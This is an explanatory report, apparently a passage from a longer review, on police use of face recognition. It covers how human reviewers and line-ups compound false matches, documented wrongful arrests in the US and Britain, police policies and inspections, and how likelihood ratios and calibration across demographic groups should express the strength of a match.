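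People also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with a live person. White, Kemp and colleagues found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when the person was in front of them. The officers were no more accurate than students.

The matcher in the 2015 study is now old, but a better one would not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. It would put the right person on the list more often, but when he was not in the gallery, it would also find strangers who look more like him. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment on the effect of list length, in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners made more false identifications and found the right person less often.

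### How the software's verdict influences the reviewer

When people see the software's answer, they become more accurate on average but worse at catching its mistakes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated matcher's answer, and then answered again. They had been told, correctly, that the matcher was right 92.3% of the time.

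Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the matcher's. On the six pairs that the matcher got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its original level, depending on the viewing time, because they abandoned correct answers. When their first answer to one of these pairs was a guess, they switched to the matcher's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% when they had been sure. Participants could no longer see the faces when they decided whether to switch, whereas a police reviewer could check them again.

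The errors in that experiment were on difficult pairs, but participants in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) also often failed to correct the matcher on easy ones. The matcher was set to err only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly by themselves. Participants also overruled many of its correct decisions.

Telling people to ignore the machine's verdict does not remove its influence, according to earlier research reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In their own experiment, Kokje and colleagues told participants that different matchers were 95% or 70% accurate, but all the verdicts came from the same matcher. Participants relied on it more when they believed it was 95% accurate. An officer who has heard that a system is 99.9% accurate may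 therefore accept false matches that he would otherwise have questioned.

### Scores, ranks and criminal records

Many police systems also display a similarity score and personal details beside each candidate. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effects of both on 149 members of the public. Each participant compared a face from a real surveillance image with three candidates, all presumably innocent.

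In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the culprit, but the score did not affect whom they picked, and each candidate received about a third of the identifications. In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. The candidate with the criminal record received 51% of the identifications, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two.

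This suggests that showing a reviewer a criminal record is more dangerous than showing a score, but the comparison is weak. The score task used only white faces and the record task only Black faces. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. Regardless of how the tasks compare, it is worrying that 74% of participants in the score task and 57% in the record task identified one of the three innocent men.

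The evidence on how a candidate's rank affects reviewers comes from fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues, who shuffled the candidates from database searches before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was the right one. In an earlier study, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Experts are therefore open to these influences too, although neither study tested experts reviewing face searches.

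### Training and selection

White and colleagues could not tell whether training caused the specialist examiners' high scores. People who are naturally good at matching faces may stay in the job, and examiners also learn from feedback and from discussing cases with colleagues. Stewart and Kukucka describe the training benefits found in other research as small and inconsistent. Teaching people to compare particular facial features is more promising and has improved the accuracy of novices.

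Many users have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 GAO report that found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users in seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. White and colleagues propose testing staff and choosing those who score well. Because results ranged from 20% to 85% among people in the same passport office, selection could probably achieve more than a short course, and at little cost.

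### Independent second review

A second reviewer helps most if she does not know the first one's answer. If each of two reviewers accepts 21% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4.4%. But as with fingerprints, reviewers accept some false matches far more often than others. If they accept half of the false matches 2% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, the average is still 21%, but two reviewers will both accept about 8%. That is well below the 21% for one reviewer, but nearly twice the 4.4% from the simple calculation.

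Stewart and Kukucka recommend this kind of blind verification for face searches but did not test it. The official British procedure does not meet their standard, because the investigating officer receives a match only after an operator has confirmed it.

### Hiding or delaying the software's answer

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend hiding scores and personal details and shuffling the candidates, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Hiding the scores should reduce accuracy very little. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje and colleagues found no benefit from showing similarity scores alongside the software's verdict, whether everyone saw them or only those who asked.

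Delaying the software's verdict had mixed results in the same study. In one experiment, 86 people judged each pair first and saw the verdict only if they disagreed with it. They were right 93.17% of the time, marginally better than the software's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw the verdict from the start.

The method also let through more of the software's errors. The software was wrong on only nine pairs (7.5%). Participants ended up agreeing with about 28% of those errors when they saw the verdict from the start, and with about 38% when they judged first. If a person's first answer matched the software's error, nothing prompted a second look. With so few errors, the size of the difference is uncertain, but a police force that wants reviewers to catch false matches should not judge a procedure by its overall accuracy alone.

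### Combining separate judgements

Another option is to have the person and the software rate each pair separately, then average their ratings. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues tried this in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), using existing data from 73 people, including forensic examiners and students. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

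| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 |
| Every person averaged with the software | 0.962 |
| Only people close to the software's accuracy averaged with it | 0.969 |
| Two people averaged, paired at random | 0.946 |
| Two people averaged, in the best possible pairings | 0.973 |

Averaging a person's answers with the software's helped when the two were about equally accurate. A person could be somewhat worse than the software and still improve the result, because the two made different mistakes. But a quarter of the people made it worse. In a second test, with 184 people and harder pairs, averaging everyone with the software scored 0.944, below the software's 0.958 alone. The selective method did better in both tests, although Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data, which overstates its accuracy. The method also ignores the weakest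 reviewers and accepts the software's answer instead, so no human checks those cases.

The software in these tests dates from 2015 and 2017. Today's best matchers are far more accurate on good photographs, so fewer people would be accurate enough to improve their results. The tests also included pairs with both high and low similarity scores, whereas police reviewers see only faces that the software has already scored as similar. Averaging a reviewer's judgment with that score would do little to separate the right person from a close lookalike, and the decision would still depend mainly on the reviewer.

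## How do false matches lead to wrongful arrests?

Wrongful arrests from false matches usually happen because police treat a resemblance as an identification and do not check whether the person could have committed the crime. In many of the known cases in the United States, police searched with a poor picture, and the software returned someone who looked like the culprit. A witness then picked that person from a set of photographs, and an officer obtained an arrest warrant without telling the judge how weak the evidence was.

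### From a grainy picture to a warrant

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face search, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, in Fort Myers. A restaurant employee picked his photograph from a line-up, and police used that identification and the search result to get a warrant, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. Officers arrested him in August 2024. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, but that it took him nearly a year to get the arrest wiped from his record.

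Dillon is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for bans on police face recognition. An American judge may issue an arrest warrant only if police show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the person committed the crime, and the judge depends on the officer for the facts. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that the officer did not tell the judge several facts the officer knew. The probe was of low quality. According to the complaint, police had searched licence plate records, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which is implausible for Dillon, who lived five hours away. Dillon had also denied the accusation, and he had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

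Accounts of the case differ. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives Dillon's first name as Richard and dates the arrest to 2023. ABC News reports Dillon's allegation that the software gave a "93% match". That score does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same man. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system for agencies across Florida, replied that its results are never "matches" and that its training makes this clear. It said the officer was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon's photograph appeared in the results, but did not mention the line-up in its statement. Dillon and the sheriff's office agree that the search result could not justify an arrest, but disagree about whether the agencies that ran the search and operate the system share the blame.

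### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

If face recognition software picks out an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, a witness may well pick him out of a line-up for the same reason. Although the witness saw the culprit in person, the line-up is not fully separate confirmation, because it also depends on facial resemblance.

American police typically show the witness the suspect's photograph among five "fillers", pictures of people they do not suspect. As the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* points out, a face search is designed to find people who look like the culprit, so the person it finds will probably look more like him than the fillers do. A witness who assumes that the culprit is in the line-up will tend to choose the face that most resembles the culprit's.

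An invented example shows how much this weakens an identification. Police hold 200 line-ups, 100 with a guilty suspect and 100 with an innocent one. Witnesses pick 60 of the guilty suspects. How many of the innocent suspects they pick depends on how police found those suspects.

| How police found the innocent suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are wrong |
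|---|---|---|---|
| By means unrelated to their looks | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| By a face search | 60 | 40 | 40% |

In the first row, a witness's pick is strong evidence, because witnesses choose guilty suspects 12 times as often as innocent ones. In the second, the ratio is only 1.5, so a pick adds little to what police already knew. The real figures depend on the witness, the fillers and the size of the gallery. Argueta and colleagues found the same kind of effect in their lineup experiments, where witnesses made more wrong identifications when the lookalike came from a larger gallery. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind.

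A second eyewitness does not correct a false match if both witnesses are looking at the same lookalike. Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, was jailed over a car theft in Jacksonville, Florida. Prosecutors cited an 85% face match and two eyewitness identifications before they dropped the case, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. That report gives his time in jail as more than 50 days, while Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* gives it as nearly three months. Richardson says investigators never checked whether he had been in Florida.

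Better fillers would reduce the risk of misidentification, because if all six people in a lineup resembled the culprit equally, a witness who merely chose the closest face would pick an innocent suspect only about one time in six. But evidence that does not depend on the face, such as where the person was, provides a much stronger test of a match. Yu and Wessler describe several cases in which such evidence, or an obvious physical difference, suggested that police had arrested the wrong person.

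| Person arrested | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results, which police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | Tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect's |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, 2022 | He lived in another state and had never been to Louisiana, where the crime took place |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
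| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | She lived far from Fargo, North Dakota, where police obtained the warrant |

### When officers compare the pictures themselves

In other cases no witness viewed a line-up, and an officer confirmed the match only by comparing the two faces. On 8 January 2026 police in Southampton, in southern England, arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had found him by searching the Police National Database. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered to show officers he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they held him for nearly ten hours. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the suspect was clean-shaven and looked about ten years younger. He also says officers laughed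 when he asked whether the man in the footage looked anything like him.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress and told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force says the arrest was lawful because the investigating officers made their own visual assessment after the match. Whatever its legal merit, this is a weak defence of the decision. The software had already picked Choudhury for his resemblance to the suspect, and people who know a matcher's result often accept its mistakes. Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the police photograph was more than four years old. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, the claim against the force includes false imprisonment and breaches of data protection and equality law.

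An earlier search by South Wales Police had produced a much weaker result. A member of the public gave the force a picture of a stalker, and the software ranked a Black man 32nd on its candidate list, with a score of 37.3%. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by his barrister's chambers, One Pump Court, describes 70% as the reasonable level. The operator still named him as a possible match, and officers arrested him, searched his home and car, and downloaded data from his devices. About 13 hours later, his solicitor asked to see the picture and saw at once that it showed somebody else, and police agreed. The force accepted his settlement offer in late November 2025.

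In both cases, according to the men's lawyers, people who had not chosen the match quickly saw that it was wrong. Before the arrest, police could have shown the two pictures to an officer who did not know that software had linked them. This check would have taken only a few minutes, though it would not catch a false match between two people who look nearly identical.

The arrest of Kimberlee Williams shows how officers can lose track of where a match came from. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. An unidentified person on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026), the investigator told police in Montgomery County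 that the person who replied had used facial recognition software, and that a comparison of arrest photographs with the bank's pictures had then identified Williams. Yu and Wessler report that he told police in the other two counties only that somebody had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation.

The result of one anonymous search therefore looked to police in the other two counties like an identification made by a person and supported by another police investigation. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Detectives compared the pictures but, by the ACLU's account, did not check where she had been, although her social media posts showed Oklahoma locations. They also did not investigate the name on a fraudulent cheque, and their warrant applications did not disclose the face search. She spent six months in jail after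 her arrest in June 2021.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith of Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

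Osorio accuses Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on a face match. His complaint cites the department's own policy, which treats a match as a lead that cannot establish identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from many claims for damages unless the plaintiff shows a breach of clearly established law. He argued that Osorio had not shown one, but the judge rejected that argument for now. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

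The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. At that stage a court takes the facts in the complaint as true, so he has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other judges, and a higher court could reverse it.

The principle would clearly apply to a case like Reid's. According to the ACLU, Louisiana police sought a warrant in that case based only on a search with Clearview AI's software. Their agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must verify the results. It is less clear how the principle would apply to Dillon or Richardson, because police or prosecutors in those cases could also point to a witness. The ruling does not settle whether a witness corroborates a match by picking the software's lookalike out of a line-up, and that question affects at least half of the arrests on Yu and Wessler's list.

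### Detroit's rules

In three Detroit cases, the ACLU reports, police obtained an arrest warrant based solely on a false face match and a witness who chose the matched person from a line-up. They arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. The last two arrests came after the department adopted a policy in September 2019 that described a face search result as an investigative lead, "not to be considered a positive identification", and required further investigation.

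The policy required further investigation, but it failed because officers could count a line-up as that investigation. After Woodruff's case became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up could "taint the photo lineup" by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect.

Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement the department no longer lets officers request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. Officers also need other evidence, such as evidence that places the suspect at the scene. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. This requirement is a better safeguard than a general warning because a supervisor or judge can check whether the extra evidence exists.

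Yu and Wessler's list, published in April 2026, contains no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. This is only weak evidence that the new rule works, because there was also no known case in the 16 months between her arrest and the settlement, and wrongful arrests can take years to become known.

The ACLU argues that such rules are not enough because police have repeatedly failed to investigate matches properly. It considers bans, which more than 20 American jurisdictions have adopted, the best protection. A ban prevents wrongful arrests of this kind, but police also lose every correct lead. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how common wrongful arrests and correct leads are, which cannot be determined from the published counts.

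### How many wrongful arrests are there?

Counts of these arrests in the United States differ mainly because they were made at different times and from incomplete information. The ACLU knew of at least seven cases in 2024, and one count in March 2026 was still "at least nine". In April, Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people by name. In June, CBS News reported "over a dozen". Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reported that Dillon was at least the fifteenth by the ACLU's count.

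All fourteen arrests on the April list had taken place by August 2025, so the rise from nine to fifteen does not mean that police wrongly arrested six more people in the spring of 2026. Nine of the fourteen had taken place by the end of 2023, before the ACLU counted seven. Kimberlee Williams was added to the list almost five years after her arrest. Dillon was already on the list in April, so the fifteenth case must be someone else's.

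The April list also omits Osorio, Richardson and Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., who alleges in a lawsuit that Houston police wrongly arrested him after a similar series of failures. Adding these three gives seventeen named people, although courts have not tested some of their allegations.

The true number is probably higher because people often do not learn that a face search led police to them. Choudhury found out a week after his arrest, and only because he had complained. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Wilding (2026) reports that two solicitors are working on further British claims, and asks how many people police have questioned or arrested without telling them how they became suspects. If prosecutors quickly drop the charges, the defendant has little reason to pay a lawyer to find out. A defendant who pleads guilty to a crime he did not commit would not appear in the count.

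Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate without a total to divide it by. Thousands of American agencies use face recognition, and nobody publishes the number of searches they run. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison company CaraComp that cites the police inspectorate, reports that British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. The two British wrongful arrests described above amount to about one per 146,000 searches. But this counts only the wrongful arrests that became public, and most searches do not lead to an arrest. The chance that an arrest after a match is of the wrong person could be hundreds of times higher. To calculate it, police would have to record every arrest that followed a search and find out how many were of the wrong person.

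### The police case for face searches

Police and ministers argue that the known mistakes are few compared with the crimes that face recognition helps to solve. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the technology helps police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". Wilding quotes the policing minister, Sarah Jones, calling it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Searches can also identify missing people and the dead. A correct lead can clear an innocent suspect by pointing to someone else, whom other evidence then confirms as the culprit.

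How often a facial search produces a match can vary greatly with the task. Most of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 used the Police National Database, and only 1.5% of those produced a match or lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* also covers searches of CAID, a national database of child abuse images. The totals imply that 24 of 193 CAID searches (12%) produced a match or verified an image. The Commissioner concludes that these searches have contributed somewhat to investigations of online child sexual abuse.

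Police also arrest innocent people without using software. Choudhury's photograph was on file only because officers had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Witnesses and officers misidentify people too, and no published evidence shows whether arrests that begin with a face search are wrong more often than similar arrests that do not. But face searches do add a distinct risk, because they can make a suspect of someone hundreds of miles away who has no other connection with the crime.

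### What British inspectors found

In 2025 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to search every investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Later that year, after the National Physical Laboratory had found bias in the matcher, the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. The Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test reports that the police were "confident" that their training and procedures protected the public from that bias.

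The inspectors' findings, published on 11 November 2026, do not support that confidence. Some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs in the gallery that they should have deleted.

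About 74% of the 291,341 searches, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match, and each time an officer had to decide what to do with the result. The 74% figure does not measure how many results identified the right person. Even if officers mishandled only one result in 1,000, more than 200 investigations a year would go wrong in some way, though not all would end in an arrest.

CaraComp reports that police do not always log their face searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. A defence lawyer or supervisor could not then find out that the case began with a face search, or check how good the picture was and how high the suspect ranked among the matches.

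Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and were pleased that inspectors had recognised its possibilities. The inspectors want stronger national standards and clearer legislation. A week before they reported, the Home Office announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog for its use.

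## How should the strength of a match be reported to investigators and courts?

Experts disagree on how to report the strength of a match, but none of the main proposals treats a similarity score as the probability that two images show the same person. Many European forensic institutes prefer a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two samples come from the same person than if they come from different people. Science advisers to the US president preferred a plain conclusion with an error rate measured in tests, and many police forces treat a match only as an investigative lead. The same match can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on what else is known about the case.

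### From a score to the odds of identity

A similarity score, such as the 85% in Jalil Richardson's case or the 93% in Robert Dillon's, is not the probability that the matched person is the culprit. That probability also depends on how often the software gives strangers a score that high and how many other people could be the culprit.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Let S mean that both images show the same person, D that they show different people, and E the evidence, which here is the score. There are two ways to calculate the probability that S and E are both true, and they must agree:

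P(S) × P(E given S) = P(E) × P(S given E).

The same holds for D. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for D removes P(E) and leaves

P(S given E) / P(D given E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given D)],

or posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds describe how likely it was, before anyone considered the match, that the suspect was the person in the picture. The posterior odds include the match.

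Suppose a match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the culprit is equally likely to be any one of a group of people that includes the suspect. The table shows how likely the suspect is to be the culprit for groups of different sizes. The largest group has as many people as the Police National Database has facial records.

| People who could be the culprit | Odds that the suspect is the culprit | Probability |
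|---|---|---|
| 16.5 million | 1 to 16,500 | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A suspect whom police found only by searching the whole database belongs in the first row. If other evidence, such as a list of staff with keys to the building, narrows the pool to 100 people, he belongs in the last row. The same problem arises with guns. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which 100,000 guns are equally likely at first, so a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one of them raises its odds to only 1 to 10.

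Someone who ignores the prior odds commits the prosecutor's fallacy. They might reason that because only one stranger in 1,000 would score as high as the suspect, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the suspect is a stranger. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a framework in which the expert estimates the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds.

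The formula also shows how little evidence a line-up can add after a face search. In the earlier invented example, the witness's choice had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the odds only from 1:16,500 to 1:11,000.

### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

The simplest way to calculate the strength of a match uses the error rates at the threshold. If a matcher accepts 98% of mated pairs and one in 10,000 non-mated pairs, a match is 9,800 times as likely for a mated pair as for a non-mated pair. But this gives every match the same strength, whether the score barely reached the threshold or was far above it.

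A better method calculates the likelihood ratio from the score itself. In an invented example, scores follow a bell curve centred on 20 for non-mated pairs and on 70 for mated pairs, both with a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood ratio is the height of the mated curve at the observed score divided by the height of the non-mated curve at that score. It is about 12 for a score of 50, 1,800 for 60 and 270,000 for 70. With a threshold of 60, using the error rates instead would give every match a ratio of about 27,000, which is 15 times too high for a match exactly at the threshold.

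Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so analysts use scores from pairs whose identities they know to work out how to convert scores into likelihood ratios. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) mentions two common techniques. Logistic regression assumes a smooth relationship between the score and the odds, while the pool adjacent violators method assumes only that a higher score is never weaker evidence than a lower one. Both lose information because a single score doesn't show separately how similar the two samples are and how common their features are. Feature-based methods keep this information by modeling the measurements themselves, but that is hard to do with a neural network's template.

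The strength of a match is also hard to estimate at the highest scores, because few non-mated pairs score that high. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated fingers. One print of each finger was blurred and distorted, and the prints were used in 10,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated comparisons. A score of 20 was about ten times as common among mated pairs as among non-mated pairs. The highest non-mated score was 36, while mated scores went up to 227, so the data set no upper limit on the likelihood ratio for scores above 36. Any large ratio reported for such a score comes mainly from the analyst's assumptions about the shape of the score distributions. Laboratories can reduce this problem by capping the ratio at a level that their test data can support.

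### How testers check calibration

In a well-calibrated system, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 occurs 1,000 times as often among mated pairs as among non-mated ones, so no more than one non-mated pair in 1,000 will receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. Testers check this on pairs they did not use to fit the conversion from scores to ratios.

A common summary of the results is Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

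Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs].

Here LR is the likelihood ratio the system gave each pair. A ratio of 1,000 carries a penalty of 0.001 if the pair is mated but about 10 if it is not, so confident mistakes raise the Cllr sharply. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, and it provides no information but does not mislead. A system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than none.

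Cllr rises with both poor calibration and a poor ability to tell people apart. To separate the two effects, testers recalculate it after converting the same scores in the best possible way, which gives a lower figure, the minimum Cllr. The difference between the two figures is the amount that poor calibration adds to Cllr.

A conversion from scores to likelihood ratios can be right on average but wrong for each group, because the errors cancel out. In the bell-curve example, suppose that strangers in a second group have scores centred on 30 instead of 20. A score of 60 then has a likelihood ratio of 1,800 in the first group and 55 in the second. A conversion fitted to an equal mix of both groups would give everyone with that score a ratio of about 106, which is a seventeenth of the correct figure for the first group and twice that for the second.

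### One calibration for different groups

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, measured this effect at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Few collections of CCTV images include many known people from each group, so he used image generators to create 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, both sexes and five age bands. Each had a passport photograph and pictures in everyday scenes. He degraded the scenes into CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera. He then ran 689,484 comparisons through eight face matchers, seven open-source and one a commercial product used in forensic work.

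The table shows results for the commercial matcher, with the threshold set separately for each type of image to give one false match in 1,000 non-mated pairs. The last column compares the groups whose likelihood ratios were most overstated and most understated.

| Images compared with a passport photograph | Mated pairs missed | Cllr | Gap between the extreme groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-quality scenes | 13.2% | 0.115 | 2.6-fold |
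| CCTV stills | 17.1% | 0.127 | 7.4-fold |
| Video | 44.0% | 0.347 | 4.5-fold |

The ancestry groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, Geradts found that the matchers falsely matched strangers of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry two to three times as often as average, but almost never falsely matched Europeans. Relative to the average group, using one calibration for everyone overstated the evidence about twofold for Indonesian faces and understated it about 2.6-fold for Northern European ones, a gap of more than fivefold. These figures are averages over seven matchers.

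A reported ratio of 1,000 could therefore correspond to about 470 for an Indonesian suspect and 2,600 for a Northern European one. If 100 people could be the culprit, the odds that the suspect is the culprit would be about 5 to 1 for the Indonesian and 26 to 1 for the Northern European, instead of 10 to 1. This error is serious and systematic, but it is far smaller than the error of treating a suspect found in a national search as one of only 100 possible culprits.

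More accurate matchers were not necessarily fairer. The open-source matcher with the best Cllr on CCTV stills had the largest gap between groups on video. Taking image quality into account improved another matcher's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26 but did not change its gap between groups.

Synthetic faces may look too alike within some groups. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. A second generator roughly halved the gap in likelihood ratios. The pictures also lacked realistic ageing and changes of expression, so two pictures of the same person were probably easier to match than they would be in casework.

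For this reason he repeated the test on real faces. In one collection of 800 people, the gap between the extreme groups ranged from 6-fold to 15-fold, depending on the matcher. In another, with 4,000 people and cleaner pictures, it was about 2-fold. Results from both collections confirmed that a single calibration overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white faces, but the results for East Asian faces differed between the two. The direction of the main bias is therefore well supported, but its size in a real case is unknown.

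Geradts advises against a separate calibration for each demographic group, because an expert would have to establish the suspect's group and use it in calculating the evidence against him, and because it did not improve the overall Cllr. He prefers to adjust each score by comparing the face with a fixed set of 600 others, which requires no demographic labels. One version roughly halved the gap on synthetic video. But on real surveillance pictures it gave 4% to 7% of non-mated pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, so laboratories would have to validate any such adjustment before using it in court.

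A software setting can also make validation results look better than they should. With its default minimum face size, the commercial matcher found no face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV and video images in which the face was small. A laboratory that left those images out of its validation would have excluded many of the hardest ones.

### The case for likelihood ratios, and Lund and Iyer's critique

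The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, the Royal Statistical Society and forensic bodies in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand support likelihood ratios, according to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*. Supporters argue that an examiner who declares an identification in effect gives it a probability of 100%, which she cannot do without making assumptions about the rest of the case. With a likelihood ratio, she evaluates only the evidence she has examined.

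Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, object that a likelihood ratio depends on the expert's choice of data, statistical model and population of alternative suspects, so it is not a measurement like a weight or a length. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio, and the rule does not justify substituting an expert's. Lund and Iyer want experts who report a ratio to show the range of values that other reasonable assumptions would produce.

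Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) defend likelihood ratios in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*. They say that jurors have always been free to accept, reject or adjust an expert's ratio after cross-examination, and that nobody has ever suggested otherwise, so the criticism is a straw man. They add that every kind of conclusion depends on judgement, including the categorical ones that courts accept without complaint. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, also criticise the claim that decision theory does not support reporting a ratio.

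In a 1992 article quoted in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022), Robertson and Vignaux wanted the expert to tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". It was therefore an overstatement to say that nobody had suggested this. Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply.

Both sides want experts to disclose their methods and test results, so they are closer in practice than their language suggests. They disagree about how much a ratio is worth without those results. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) describes two experts who give the same opinion, one who has made no errors in many realistic tests and another who has made several errors in only a few tests. A sensible juror would give the first expert's opinion more weight, even if both reported the same ratio.

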